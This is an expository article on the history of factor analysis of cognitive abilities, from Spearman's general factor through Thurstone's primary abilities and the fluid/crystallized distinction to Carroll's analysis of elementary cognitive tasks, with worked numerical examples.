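# Carroll's three-stratum theory of cognitive abilities, elementary cognitive tasks, and their use in evaluating AI

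## What factor analysis finds in test scores

The American psychologist John B. Carroll published the three-stratum theory of human mental abilities in 1993. It sorts abilities into three layers, or strata, by how broadly they apply. The bottom stratum contains many narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle stratum contains a smaller number of broad ones, such as reasoning with unfamiliar material, and the top contains one general ability. Carroll derived the strata by applying a statistical method called factor analysis to the scores of large groups of people on batteries of tests. Researchers now apply the same method to AI systems, with a collection of models in place of the group of people, so it matters what the method can and can't find in a table of scores.

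### Correlation and Spearman's general factor

Suppose a few hundred people take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. The correlation between the tests, written *r*, measures how closely people's standing on one matches their standing on the other. To get it, first put both tests on the same scale: subtract the group's average from each person's score and divide by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Then multiply each person's two rescaled scores and average the products over all *N* people:

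$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_{i1}\,z_{i2}$$

People who are above average on both tests, or below average on both, raise *r*, while people who are above on one and below on the other lower it. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that knowing a score on one test does not improve a straight-line prediction of the score on the other. The square of *r* is the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in one test's scores that such a prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance.

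In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported correlations of this kind for schoolchildren. One of his tables covers 22 boys at a preparatory school. It includes their places in four school subjects, which Spearman adjusted for age, and their rankings in music and in a laboratory test of pitch discrimination, the ability to hear which of two close tones is higher.

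| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every number is positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Twenty-two boys are weak evidence for it, because by the standard calculation a correlation of 0.40 in a sample that small is compatible with true values from about zero to 0.70. But *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks the pattern among the most replicated findings in psychology. Scores on different cognitive tests nearly all correlate positively, though *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, points to low, zero and even negative correlations in an archive of hundreds of test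 data sets.

Spearman also noticed that the correlations in his table shrink, with few exceptions, towards the right and towards the bottom. A single common factor would produce this pattern. If each measure *j* depends on one shared quantity to a degree $a_j$, and shares nothing else with the other measures, then the correlation between measures *j* and *k* is $a_j \times a_k$. Dividing a third measure's correlation with classics by its correlation with English cancels $a_k$, so the ratio should be the same for every third measure. The ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music, which is close agreement for so few boys.

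Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and deliberately left open what it was. Later psychologists called this general factor *g*. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that it correlated 0.99 with classics and 0.70 with music. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so by his figures about half of the differences in music came from something else. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in modern intelligence tests.

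One result in the 1904 paper did not fit a single factor. Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones. The Latin pair correlated 0.66 with each other, the French pair 0.71, and the correlations between Latin and French exercises averaged 0.59. If one function explained all these correlations, dividing 0.59 by $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.71}$ should give roughly 1, but it gives 0.86. Spearman squared this and attributed 74 per cent of what each pair had in common to an element shared by both pairs, and the remaining 26 per cent to something specific to the pair. Tests that closely resemble each other share something extra, which a model with only *g* cannot represent.

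### Several factors at once

The remedy is to allow more than one factor. The analyst then writes each person's score on each test as a weighted sum of factors plus a remainder:

$$z_{ij} = a_{j1}F_{i1} + a_{j2}F_{i2} + \dots + a_{jm}F_{im} + u_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is person *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*. The *F*s are factors, which are unobserved variables that the analyst infers from the correlations among tests and uses to summarise those correlations. The weights *a* are loadings, which measure how strongly scores on a test depend on each factor. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, describe loadings as regression coefficients whose predictors, unusually, are unobserved. A test's loadings are the same for everyone in the group, while the value of a factor differs from person to person. The remainder *u*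 includes whatever affects that test alone, including luck and measurement error. The variance in a test's scores that comes from the factors is its common variance, and the variance from *u* is its unique variance. The analyst looks for loadings that imply correlations as close as possible to the observed ones.

In a hypothetical battery of six tests, two are verbal (vocabulary and reading comprehension), two are spatial (mental rotation and paper folding) and two are numerical (addition and multiplication). Each test loads 0.8 on its own factor and zero on the other two, and the three factors correlate 0.5 with one another. Each test therefore has a common variance of 0.8² = 0.64 and a unique variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

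The correlation between two tests is the product of the numbers along the route that connects them. Vocabulary and reading comprehension both load 0.8 on the verbal factor, so they correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Vocabulary and addition connect only through the correlation between the verbal and number factors, so they correlate 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. Of the fifteen pairs, three correlate 0.64 and twelve correlate 0.32. This is a positive manifold in which tests that share a factor correlate more strongly. Spearman's Latin and French calculation recovers the correlation between the factors here too, since 0.32 divided by $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.64}$ is 0.5.

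The example starts with factors and derives correlations. A real analyst has to work from correlations to factors, and different sets of factors can produce the same correlations. In a simpler case, a verbal and a spatial factor are uncorrelated, one test loads 0.8 on the verbal factor only, and another loads 0.8 on the spatial factor only. An analyst could replace these factors with a "general" factor that combines both and a "verbal versus spatial" factor that contrasts them. The verbal test would then load about 0.57 on each, and the spatial test would load about 0.57 on the general factor and −0.57 on the contrast. The two tests would still correlate zero, since 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, and each would still have a common variance of 0.64, so both pairs of factors fit the data equally well.

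Moving between such equivalent descriptions is called rotation, because it amounts to turning the axes of a graph, which represent the factors, while the tests stay in place. The analyst has to choose a position by some further rule, such as making as many loadings as possible close to zero. L. L. Thurstone, the Chicago psychologist who extended factor analysis to many factors in the 1930s, stressed the importance of this choice. Beaujean (2015) notes in *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence* that Thurstone's mathematics was not very different from Spearman's. The two men disagreed mainly about whether *g* or the narrower factors had more psychological meaning.

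Some rotations keep the factors uncorrelated, while others let them correlate, as in the six-test battery. When factors correlate, the analyst can explain their correlations by factoring them in turn. This yields a second-order factor, which has no tests of its own and is inferred only from the correlations among the first-order factors. In the battery, the verbal, spatial and number factors correlate at 0.5 with one another. If all three have the same loading *b* on a single second-order factor, then *b* × *b* must equal 0.5, which makes *b* about 0.71. The second-order factor then reproduces all three correlations and accounts for half the variance of each first-order factor, and the other half is specific to that factor.

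Three first-order factors have only three correlations among them, just enough to fix three loadings. Unless those correlations are very uneven, a perfect match follows from the algebra and is no evidence that a general factor exists. Testing for one requires at least four first-order factors. Beaujean reports Carroll's own complaint that many older studies had measured too few things to estimate *g* robustly in this way.

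### The higher-order and the bi-factor model

Two common types of model combine *g* with the narrower factors. In a higher-order model, *g* affects the tests only through the narrower factors. A person high in *g* tends to be high in verbal ability, and does well on vocabulary tests for that reason. In a bi-factor model, *g* and the narrower factors each affect the tests directly, and the narrower factors are independent of *g* and of one another. "Verbal ability" therefore includes *g*'s contribution in the higher-order model, but covers only what verbal tests share beyond *g* in the bi-factor model.

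The six-test battery can't distinguish the higher-order model from the bi-factor model. If every test loads about 0.57 on *g* and about 0.57 on its own narrower factor, tests of the same kind correlate 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, and tests of different kinds correlate 0.32 through *g* alone, as before. The models can predict different correlations only when the loadings are less uniform. Kan and colleagues explain that in the higher-order model, *g* influences all the verbal tests through the same verbal factor, so the ratio of its influence to that of the rest of the verbal factor must be the same for each test. The usual bi-factor model drops this restriction, which makes it more flexible, so researchers who find that it fits their data better have to ask whether the flexibility is the reason.

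### Differences between people and processes within a person

Everything so far concerns differences within a group. A mental process that everybody has to the same degree produces no differences in scores, so factor analysis cannot detect it, however essential the process may be. The correlations also depend on who is in the group. Spearman relied on this when he dealt with an awkward study from Columbia University, in which mental tests had correlated only 0.06 on average with students' marks. Students are already a selected lot, he argued, and people who differ less yield smaller correlations. (He also blamed the testing itself, since the examiners got through twenty-two tests in forty-five minutes while noting the shape of each student's nose.)

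A diagram of factors is not necessarily a diagram of the parts of one mind. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. In it, two kinds of memory correlate 0.70 across 100 people on a single day. If each person is then tested on 100 days, the correlation across days, computed separately for each person, need not be 0.70.

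They then ran a very similar study, in which 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties each completed about 100 sessions over some six months, working on nine tasks of perceptual speed, working memory and memory for lists and locations. The pattern of correlations varied from person to person and differed greatly from the pattern between people, and *g* was much weaker within persons. The perceptual speed factor loaded 0.27 on *g* between people, but −0.06 within persons once the researchers had removed slow trends such as improvement with practice. They also tried to predict a person's result on one task from the other eight on the same day, using weights taken from the correlations between people. With the trends removed, these predictions were no better than guessing the person's own average for almost all the tasks.

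None of this refutes *g*. Schmiedek and colleagues point out that gene variants differ between people but not within one person, so *g* could have a stable cause that never shows up in daily fluctuations. But the study does undermine the inference from a loading to a mechanism. *g* seems to be more than a quirk of one battery, because the *g* factors from two different batteries correlate highly when the same people take both, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* still calls the cause of the covariation a mystery. The cause could be a single property of the brain, or an overlap in the basic processes that tests draw on, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes as the sampling model. Carroll went further, writing in a passage that Beaujean quotes that factors "represent latent causal elements in test scores". He may be right, but establishing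 this takes evidence beyond the correlations between tests.

### John B. Carroll

As a student, Carroll (1916–2003) had encountered both ways of studying the mind. He began graduate work at the University of Minnesota under B. F. Skinner, who experimented on individual rats and pigeons. According to Lubinski's (2004) obituary, *John Bissell Carroll (1916–2003)*, a talk by Thurstone convinced him that he preferred working with many tests and many people, and Skinner arranged for him to join Thurstone in Chicago in the summer of 1940. His dissertation, published the next year, was a factor analysis of verbal abilities. He spent much of his later career on the psychology of language and tests of foreign-language learning, but he kept collecting other people's test data, and in 1974 he took charge of the laboratory named after Thurstone at the University of North Carolina.

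Carroll developed two ideas from the factors. In work that began in the 1970s, he looked at what a person does during a test and proposed breaking tests into elementary cognitive tasks, each with a specified correct outcome that a person reaches through a small number of mental operations. His second idea, the three-stratum theory, arranges the factors by how general they are. For *Human Cognitive Abilities*, the 1993 book that set out the theory, he reanalysed more than 460 data sets and sorted the factors into narrow ones at stratum I, broad ones at stratum II and *g* at stratum III.

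## Thurstone's primary mental abilities and the factors found above them, 1936 to 1966

Spearman had asked whether a single general factor could account for a table of correlations. Thurstone instead asked how many factors were needed to account for it, and checked in each set of data whether any of them was general.

The change was partly mathematical. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the entries in any column of the table are a fixed multiple of the entries in any other, which is the constant ratio that Spearman found among his schoolboys. Such a table has rank one. With two factors, every column is a weighted sum of the same two columns, and the rank is two. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) stated the general rule that the rank of the table equals the smallest number of uncorrelated factors needed to reproduce the correlations exactly. The diagonal of the table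 has to hold each test's common variance, which the analyst must estimate. Sampling error keeps real data from fitting a small number of factors exactly, so the analyst adds factors until the unexplained parts of the correlations are about as small as chance would leave them.

Rank determines how many factors there are, but not which ones, because the analyst can still rotate them. Thurstone thought that asking whether there "really" are several factors when one would do was like asking how many accelerations "really" move a particle.

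### The 1934 battery

In the spring of 1934 Thurstone gave a large battery of tests to volunteers. His short autobiography, *L. L. Thurstone*, gives the numbers as 57 tests and 240 people, but *Spatial Ability* (Lohman, 1979), a reanalysis of the main American studies of spatial tests, gives 56 tests and 218 people, all college students or graduates. Thurstone published a short paper on the results in 1936 and the full report in 1938.

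Some of the tests were verbal, such as vocabulary, reading and putting scrambled sentences in order. Others involved syllogisms, rhythms, or sorting words and figures into classes. More than a dozen were spatial. In Flags, people judged whether two pictures showed the same side of a flag. In Punched Holes, they drew where the holes in a folded sheet of paper would appear on the unfolded sheet.

Thurstone extracted thirteen factors, rotated twelve of them while keeping them uncorrelated, and could name nine: space, perceptual speed, number, verbal relations, word fluency, memory, induction, deduction and a factor he called reasoning. He named each factor by looking at the tests that loaded highest on it. Flags, a quick spatial test, loaded 0.64 on the space factor, and two others, Lozenges B and Cubes, loaded 0.63.

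The harder spatial tests fitted the space factor less well. Punched Holes loaded only 0.34 on space and 0.53 on a factor that Thurstone left unnamed because a vocabulary test and a reading test also loaded highly on it. Mechanical Movements had almost no loading on space (0.07).

### Simple structure

Thurstone chose where to place the axes using a rule he called simple structure. The analyst rotates the axes until each test has sizeable loadings on a few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. Each factor then has many tests that do not involve it. The idea is that an addition test, for example, should not call on every ability a person has. Thurstone also hoped for factors that would stay the same from one battery to the next. He had complained in 1934 that the exact definition of *g* shifted with the choice of tests.

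A general factor cannot satisfy this rule because it loads on every test, so its column in the table of loadings contains no zeros. Thurstone (1944) acknowledged in *Second-Order Factors* that when a battery has such a factor, simple structure could fix the position of the other factors but not of the general one.

The hypothetical six-test battery of the previous section makes it possible to see where the general factor goes. Tests of the same kind (two verbal, two spatial, two numerical) correlate 0.64 there, and tests of different kinds correlate 0.32. If the three factors have to be uncorrelated, the simplest position gives each test a loading of about 0.75 on its own factor and 0.19 on each of the others. The correlation between vocabulary and addition is the sum of their products on the verbal, number and spatial factors:

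$$(0.75 \times 0.19) + (0.19 \times 0.75) + (0.19 \times 0.19) \approx 0.32$$

So the whole overlap between different kinds of test now appears as loadings of 0.19, well below the 0.39 that Lohman gives as Thurstone's threshold for interpreting a loading. An analyst who applied that threshold would see three separate abilities and no sign of a general one, although a general factor could account for half of the common variance of every test.

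A different rotation rule can bring the general factor back. Lohman describes a 1958 reanalysis in which Wrigley, Saunders and Neuhaus rotated Thurstone's thirteen factors by a method called quartimax. Quartimax concentrates each test's variance on as few factors as possible but does not require each factor to have tests with zero loadings, so it allows one very large factor. The reanalysis found such a factor in Thurstone's data. It was a mixture of general and verbal ability and accounted for 27.2 per cent of the battery's total variance, compared with 7.4 per cent for Thurstone's space factor.

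Thurstone always thought that abilities were correlated. In 1934 he had already argued that, since mental tests correlate positively, clusters of tests should too. But he recalled that Thorndike, Kelley and other psychologists he respected had warned him that correlated factors "would be completely unacceptable". He was already asking readers to accept many new ideas, so he published the first study with uncorrelated factors.

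### The seven abilities

Later accounts usually reduce Thurstone's results to seven primary mental abilities. The names in the table are the ones Wilhelm and Schroeders give in *Intelligence*. The tasks are typical illustrations, not Thurstone's own items.

| Ability | Typical task |
|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Choose the word closest in meaning to a given word |
| Word fluency | Write as many words as possible that begin with *s* |
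| Number facility | Do simple additions quickly |
| Spatial visualization | Decide whether a rotated figure matches the original |
| Associative memory | Learn pairs of words and numbers, then recall the number for each word |
| Perceptual speed | Find every letter *a* on a page of print |
| Reasoning | Work out the next number in a series |

Reasoning here covers the induction, deduction and reasoning factors of the 1938 report. The other six correspond to factors that Thurstone had named. Carroll later found similar factors repeatedly in other people's data and tried to match them to simple tasks.

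### Holzinger and Harman's general factor

Karl Holzinger had been one of Thurstone's freshman students in the engineering college at Minnesota, and had since worked with Spearman. As soon as the 1936 paper appeared, he and Harry Harman fitted a bi-factor model to Thurstone's correlations. They sorted the tests into groups whose tests correlated more with one another than with the rest of the battery. They then derived a general factor from the correlations between groups, and the group factors from the correlation that remained within each group. Holzinger and Harman (1938), in *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses*, reported that their group factors agreed very closely with Thurstone's descriptions of his, although they had worked independently of his analysis.

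Lohman sets out the loadings of the spatial tests in both analyses, which for five of them were as follows.

| Test | Thurstone: space | Holzinger and Harman: general | Holzinger and Harman: space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Cubes | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Form Board | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Punched Holes | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mechanical Movements | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

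The tests that Thurstone had trouble explaining have the higher general loadings. The bi-factor model accounts for Punched Holes and Mechanical Movements without an unnamed factor, by treating them as demanding tests that depend on general ability and, to a lesser extent, on spatial ability. Flags, a quick and easy test, depends mostly on the spatial factor.

Adding a general factor reduced the space factor only slightly. The space factor accounted for 6.0 per cent of the variance in the whole battery, compared with 7.4 per cent in Thurstone's analysis, and the two sets of space loadings correlated 0.85 across fourteen spatial tests. In those fourteen tests, the general factor accounted for 25.4 per cent of the variance and the space factor for 24.4 per cent.

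Thurstone's kind of solution did account for more variance overall. When Zimmerman rotated Thurstone's factors further in 1953, he got two space factors instead of one, and his thirteen factors accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in the same fourteen tests. But more than half of that, 36.9 percentage points, came from the eleven non-spatial factors, mostly from small loadings that had no interpretation. Lohman takes this as an argument for the hierarchy. It is a good argument, but Holzinger and Harman sorted their tests partly by psychological judgement, so some of the tidiness of their result came from that judgement.

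### Several descriptions of one table

The six-test battery helps again here, because the arithmetic is exact. Each of these descriptions reproduces all fifteen of its correlations.

| Description | Loadings of the vocabulary test | What connects vocabulary with addition |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated primary factors | 0.75 verbal, 0.19 number, 0.19 spatial | Small loadings on each other's factors |
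| Correlated primary factors | 0.80 verbal | A correlation of 0.5 between the verbal and number factors |
| Bi-factor model | 0.57 general, 0.57 verbal | The general factor |

Thurstone worked out the step from correlated primary factors to the bi-factor description. Suppose that a primary factor correlates *r* with a second-order general factor. The rest of the primary factor is independent of the general one, and if *u* is its weight, then

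$$r^2 + u^2 = 1$$

In the six-test battery, *r* and *u* are both about 0.71. Multiplying each by vocabulary's loading of 0.8 gives the two loadings of 0.57. Thurstone observed that some researchers preferred these remainders to the primary factors simply because the remainders are uncorrelated.

The choice between the three descriptions has to rest on grounds such as whether a factor turns up again in new test batteries and new groups of people, because giving the same six tests to more people would not help.

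### A general factor among the primary abilities

In 1941 Thurstone and his wife, Thelma Gwinn Thurstone, who designed many of the tests, published a study of eighth-grade children, aged about thirteen. The primary abilities correlated with one another, and when the Thurstones factored those correlations, they found a general factor. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) repeated the analysis with 170 first-year engineering students. Their scores on the seven abilities yielded a general factor, a reasoning factor, a verbal factor and, tentatively, a memory factor.

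The analysis of the student data extracted four factors from seven scores. Thurstone warned in 1944 that five variables cannot determine three factors, and by the same counting rule seven can determine only three. The smaller factors in the student data are therefore doubtful, but the general factor matched the one in the children despite the difference in age and schooling.

Thurstone's 1944 paper used trapezoids to illustrate what a second-order factor might mean. He drew 32 trapezoids, each defined by four lengths, and took sixteen measurements of each. He then treated the measurements as tests and the trapezoids as the people taking them. Factor analysis with simple structure recovered the four lengths as four primary factors. These correlated between 0.32 and 0.53, and a single second-order factor, with loadings of 0.71, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.45, reproduced the correlations to within 0.02.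 Thurstone deliberately chose a figure with four dimensions, because a single factor would have reproduced the correlations among three almost automatically.

The second-order factor was size. Thurstone had built the set so that trapezoids large in one dimension tended to be large in the others. If he had picked the four lengths at random, the primary factors would have been the same, but there would have been no second-order factor. If he had then added copies of every figure at two and three times the area, a second-order factor would have appeared.

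A second-order factor, including one interpreted as *g*, can reflect something real about how the members of a population came to be as they are, or only how the investigator selected them. Thurstone proposed comparing several groups selected in different ways. If one factor kept accounting for the correlations among the primary abilities, he wrote, researchers would have "an obligation to ascertain the cause". Two groups, one of schoolchildren and one of engineering students, are only a start on that comparison.

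### How far Thurstone and Spearman agreed

By this point Spearman's and Thurstone's results looked similar. Spearman reanalysed the 1934 battery in 1939. According to Lohman, he accused Thurstone of having removed *g* by rotating the factors, restored it by extracting it first, and then found verbal, spatial, numerical and memory factors in what was left. Thurstone started from the primary abilities and reached a general factor afterwards. He wrote in his autobiography that one of the second-order factors "seems to agree very well with Spearman's general intellective factor *g*". He also complained that critics made much of this support for Spearman and ignored what the primary abilities had added.

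Thurstone and Spearman's followers still disagreed about which factors came first in an explanation. Spearman's followers regarded the narrower factors as "disturbers" of *g*, while Thurstone regarded the primary abilities as the main finding and *g* as something further to explain. He thought a second-order general factor was probably more fundamental than a bi-factor general factor, because it helps define the primary abilities and is not just a separate factor alongside them. But he also expected each higher level to be harder to establish than the one below, because it rests on unstable estimates.

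The two general factors may also not have been the same. Lohman distinguishes speed tests, in which people work quickly through easy items, from power tests, in which the items are hard. In the studies he reanalysed, power tests correlated strongly with one another even when their content differed, while speed tests were largely independent. He argues that the Thurstones in 1941, like several later researchers, built their second-order factors largely out of speeded primary abilities, and that adding up such abilities cannot produce the factor that power tests share. If he is right, the two general factors were reconciled more closely in their algebra than in the abilities they measured.

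### Fluid and crystallized ability

American researchers did little with Thurstone's second level for some years. In *Factor Analysis and Psychometrika*, Mulaik describes Thurstone's followers as rejecting general factors and concentrating on simple structure. They also kept finding new primary factors. By Lohman's account, French listed 59 in 1951, and the model that J. P. Guilford published in 1967 allowed for 120. Once there were 59 factors instead of seven, a hierarchy was plainly simpler than a list.

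Raymond Cattell, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, factored the primary abilities and found two broad factors where the Thurstones had reported one general factor. In publications of 1957 and 1963 he called them fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid ability showed most strongly in tests that required reasoning with unfamiliar material, such as completing a pattern of shapes or classifying figures, and in complex spatial tests like Form Board. Cattell thought it reflected biological influences on mental development. Crystallized ability drew on the verbal, number and reasoning primaries. He thought people built it up by applying fluid ability to particular subjects, mainly through schooling and culture. The two factors correlated, as one would expect from this account.

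In 1966 Cattell and his former doctoral student John Horn reported three more second-order factors: general visualization, general speed and general fluency. Visualization was the most problematic, because Cattell placed complex spatial tests under it even though he recognised that they partly measured fluid ability. When Lohman reanalysed the data, a general factor accounted for most of the variance that those tests shared with others.

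He also found that how close the broad spatial factor lay to *g* depended on the other tests in the battery. It lay close to *g* when all the tests were spatial, and farther away when tests of perceptual speed were added. Thurstone had objected in 1934 that the definition of *g* depended on the choice of tests, and the same objection applies to at least one of the broad factors that Cattell and Horn put in place of *g*.

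The five factors of 1966 correlated with one another, so Cattell and Horn could have factored them again, as the Thurstones had done with the primary abilities. Cattell insisted that no third level was needed, and Horn later rejected *g* altogether.

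## Elementary cognitive tasks, 1974 to 1986

By the 1960s factor analysts had dozens of factors and several ways of arranging them in hierarchies, but they still named a factor as Thurstone had, by looking at the tests that loaded on it and guessing what they had in common. The loadings can't confirm such a guess. Two tests may correlate because people solve both by the same mental steps, because the same schools teach both skills well, or for some reason nobody has thought of. French, Ekstrom and Price (1963) gave researchers a standard set of tests for 24 factors. In the *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors*, they described the factors as abilities "only for convenience", since their work had produced no evidence for or against that interpretation.

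Carroll had helped choose the tests for the kit and write its descriptions. A decade later he came back to it and asked what a person has to do to answer each item. Factor analysis could not show this, but experimental psychologists had spent much of the 1960s learning to time single steps of thought.

### Timing a single mental step

A clock records only the total time between a stimulus and the answer. To estimate how long one step takes, an experimenter can compare two versions of a task that differ only by that step, or have people repeat the step a known number of times and measure how much the total time grows with each repetition.

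Letter matching, which Michael Posner and Ronald Mitchell introduced in 1967, uses the first method. Two letters appear, and the person presses a button to show whether they have the same name. The pair A–A matches in shape as well as name, while A–a matches in name only. Suppose that someone takes 520 milliseconds over A–A and 600 over A–a (both figures are invented). Either answer requires seeing the letters, comparing them and pressing a button, but A–a also requires calling up the letters' names from long-term memory. The cost of doing so is

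$$T_{\text{name}} - T_{\text{shape}} = 600 - 520 = 80 \text{ ms}$$

This assumes that adding the extra step doesn't change the others. If people look at the letters more carefully when the shapes differ, the 80 milliseconds include some of that extra looking time. Hunt (1979), in *Intelligence as an Information Processing Concept*, assumed only that matching by name relies more on learned associations with language, not that people check the shapes first and the names afterwards. On that reading, the time difference measures how efficiently a person retrieves names, not how long any one step takes.

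Memory scanning, devised by Saul Sternberg in 1966, uses repetition. The person memorises a short list of digits, sees a probe digit and decides whether it was on the list. In Sternberg's data the average time rose in a nearly straight line with the number of digits *n*, roughly as

$$T = 400 + 38n$$

Responding therefore takes about 438 milliseconds for a list of one digit and about 628 for a list of six. The slope, 38 milliseconds, is the estimated time to compare the probe with one remembered digit. The 400 milliseconds cover everything that happens once per trial, such as reading the probe and pressing the button.

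The slopes for "yes" and "no" answers were about the same. If people stopped when they found the digit, they would need only (*n* + 1)/2 comparisons on an average "yes" trial, and the "yes" slope would be half as steep as the "no" slope. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding a match. His account depends on people comparing the digits one at a time and at a steady pace, and the straight line alone doesn't establish that. A process that compares all the digits at once, but more slowly when there are more of them, can produce the same line.

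In a choice reaction task, the person rests a finger on a home button surrounded by lights, and when a light comes on, moves to the button beside it. In 1952 William Hick showed that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives:

$$T = a + b\log_2 n$$

With invented values of 300 milliseconds for *a* and 30 for *b*, one light takes 300 milliseconds, two take 330, four take 360 and eight take 390. The logarithm is the number of times a person would have to halve the alternatives to reach one, so *b* is the time per halving. The home button lets the experimenter measure the time before the finger lifts separately from the time it spends moving. This separates decision time from movement time only if people decide before they lift. Someone who lifts early and decides on the way will seem to choose quickly and move slowly.

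All three measures need many trials. Ellingson and Engle write that Clark Wissler's 1901 Columbia study, which Spearman had to explain away, failed to link mental speed with academic achievement and measured each student's reaction time with just five trials. If one person's times have a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, the average of five trials has a standard error of about 27 milliseconds, which could easily hide the differences between students. Averaging a hundred trials reduces the standard error to 6 milliseconds.

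Subtracting makes the problem worse, because it removes what the two times share and keeps the error in both. Suppose that each time has a reliability of 0.95, meaning that two separate measurements of it would correlate 0.95 across people, and that the two times correlate 0.90 with each other. If they are equally variable, the reliability of their difference is

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.90}{1 - 0.90} = 0.5$$

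Half the variance in the difference scores would then be error. Rose (1978), in *An Information Processing Approach to Performance Assessment*, checked how serious such problems were in practice by giving 54 Georgetown University students eight laboratory tasks twice, two days apart. In letter matching, the average times were almost identical to Posner and Mitchell's, and the measures of individual differences were reliable. In memory scanning, Rose again found the straight lines and equal slopes, but a person's slope and intercept were only moderately reliable from one session to the next.

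### Hunt's correlations with ability tests

Earl Hunt, a psychologist at the University of Washington, spent much of the 1970s correlating measures like these with scores on ability tests, mostly verbal ones. He expected a connection because reading means attaching words to arbitrary marks, so people who quickly recall the name of a letter should have an advantage with written language.

The tasks were only weakly related to test scores. In one study of college students and another of schoolchildren, the extra time for name matches correlated about −0.30 with test scores, so people with a smaller delay tended to score higher. Memory scanning speed was a weaker predictor. Some studies found that faster scanners had higher verbal scores, but the correlations were small and inconsistent, and in one study their direction differed between men and women. Hunt also reanalysed data from about 200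 university students who had taken part in 33 learning experiments and supplied their Scholastic Aptitude Test scores. The test scores formed a factor separate from the learning factors.

Hunt borrowed a name for this pattern from a colleague, Steven Keele: the "0.3 barrier". No single laboratory task seemed to account for more than about 10 per cent of the variance in a general intelligence test. One might hope to get past the barrier by combining tasks. Ten tasks that each correlated 0.3 with the test, and not at all with one another, would together account for 90 per cent of its variance. But the tasks do correlate with one another. If every pair correlates *c*, the share they account for together is

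$$R^2 = \frac{10 \times 0.3^2}{1 + 9c}$$

A value of *c* as low as 0.17 reduces this to 36 per cent, a multiple correlation of 0.6. Hunt reported that real batteries of such tasks seldom did better.

The barrier disappeared when researchers compared groups that differed widely in ability. Almost any laboratory measure could separate people with intellectual disabilities from university students. The slowest memory scanning on record, by people with intellectual disabilities and suspected brain damage, took more than ten times as long per item as the fastest, by an expert in memory techniques. Part of the contrast reflects the selection effect that Spearman had blamed for Columbia's low correlations. Unreliable measures would also lower the correlations. If a laboratory measure had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as about 0.30, even with a perfectly reliable ability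 test.

Hunt thought the choice of groups was only part of the explanation. He suggested that very slow basic processes hold a person back on any task, but that among people without such a handicap, how they approach a problem matters more. He compared this to basketball. Some players score by forcing their way to the basket, and height and weight predict their success well. Others back away from their opponent and shoot from a distance, which takes quickness and good depth perception. In a group with both kinds of player, height predicts scoring only weakly, although it matters a great deal to some of them.

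The subtraction and the slope used to time mental operations have a clear meaning only if everybody carries out the same steps. Lynn Cooper pointed to this assumption in a chapter of *Aptitude, Learning, and Instruction* (1981), edited by Snow, Federico and Montague. Her main example was mental rotation, in which people decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. Response time rises in a straight line with the angle between the drawings, as though people were turning one of them in their heads. Cooper reported that the line is straight for individuals as well as for averages, and that its slope varies a good deal from person to person, so most people seem to use the same method for this task at different speeds.

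People use different methods for another task, checking whether a sentence correctly describes a picture. She cited a 1978 experiment by MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews in which people's scores on a spatial test predicted the method they chose. An average over such a group would mix two different sequences of operations, so it wouldn't accurately describe either one.

The equipment may also have affected the correlations. Lansman and colleagues, including Hunt, noted that group ability tests almost always use paper and pencil, while laboratory tasks use elaborate apparatus. They designed a study to find out how much this difference had contaminated earlier results. They also replaced the general ability scores of earlier work with the more specific factors of Cattell and Horn, such as fluid and crystallized ability.

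### Carroll's analysis of the 1963 kit

Carroll treated each ability test as if it were a laboratory task and asked what it required, whereas Hunt started with laboratory tasks and looked for signs of them in ability tests. Carroll set out the idea in a 1974 research bulletin, *Psychometric Tests as Cognitive Tasks*, and in a 1976 book chapter with the same title. He drew his theory of how people handle information from Hunt's model of memory and Allen Newell's production systems, which are computer models of thought built from rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that".

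Carroll recorded three kinds of feature for each test in the kit. The first was the memory store the test drew on: a sensory buffer that holds what a person has just seen or heard, short-term memory for material in current use, an intermediate store for material learned a few minutes ago, or long-term memory for words, facts and procedures. The second was the sequence of operations and any strategies a person might add, such as rehearsing a list or grouping its items. The third was the kind of response.

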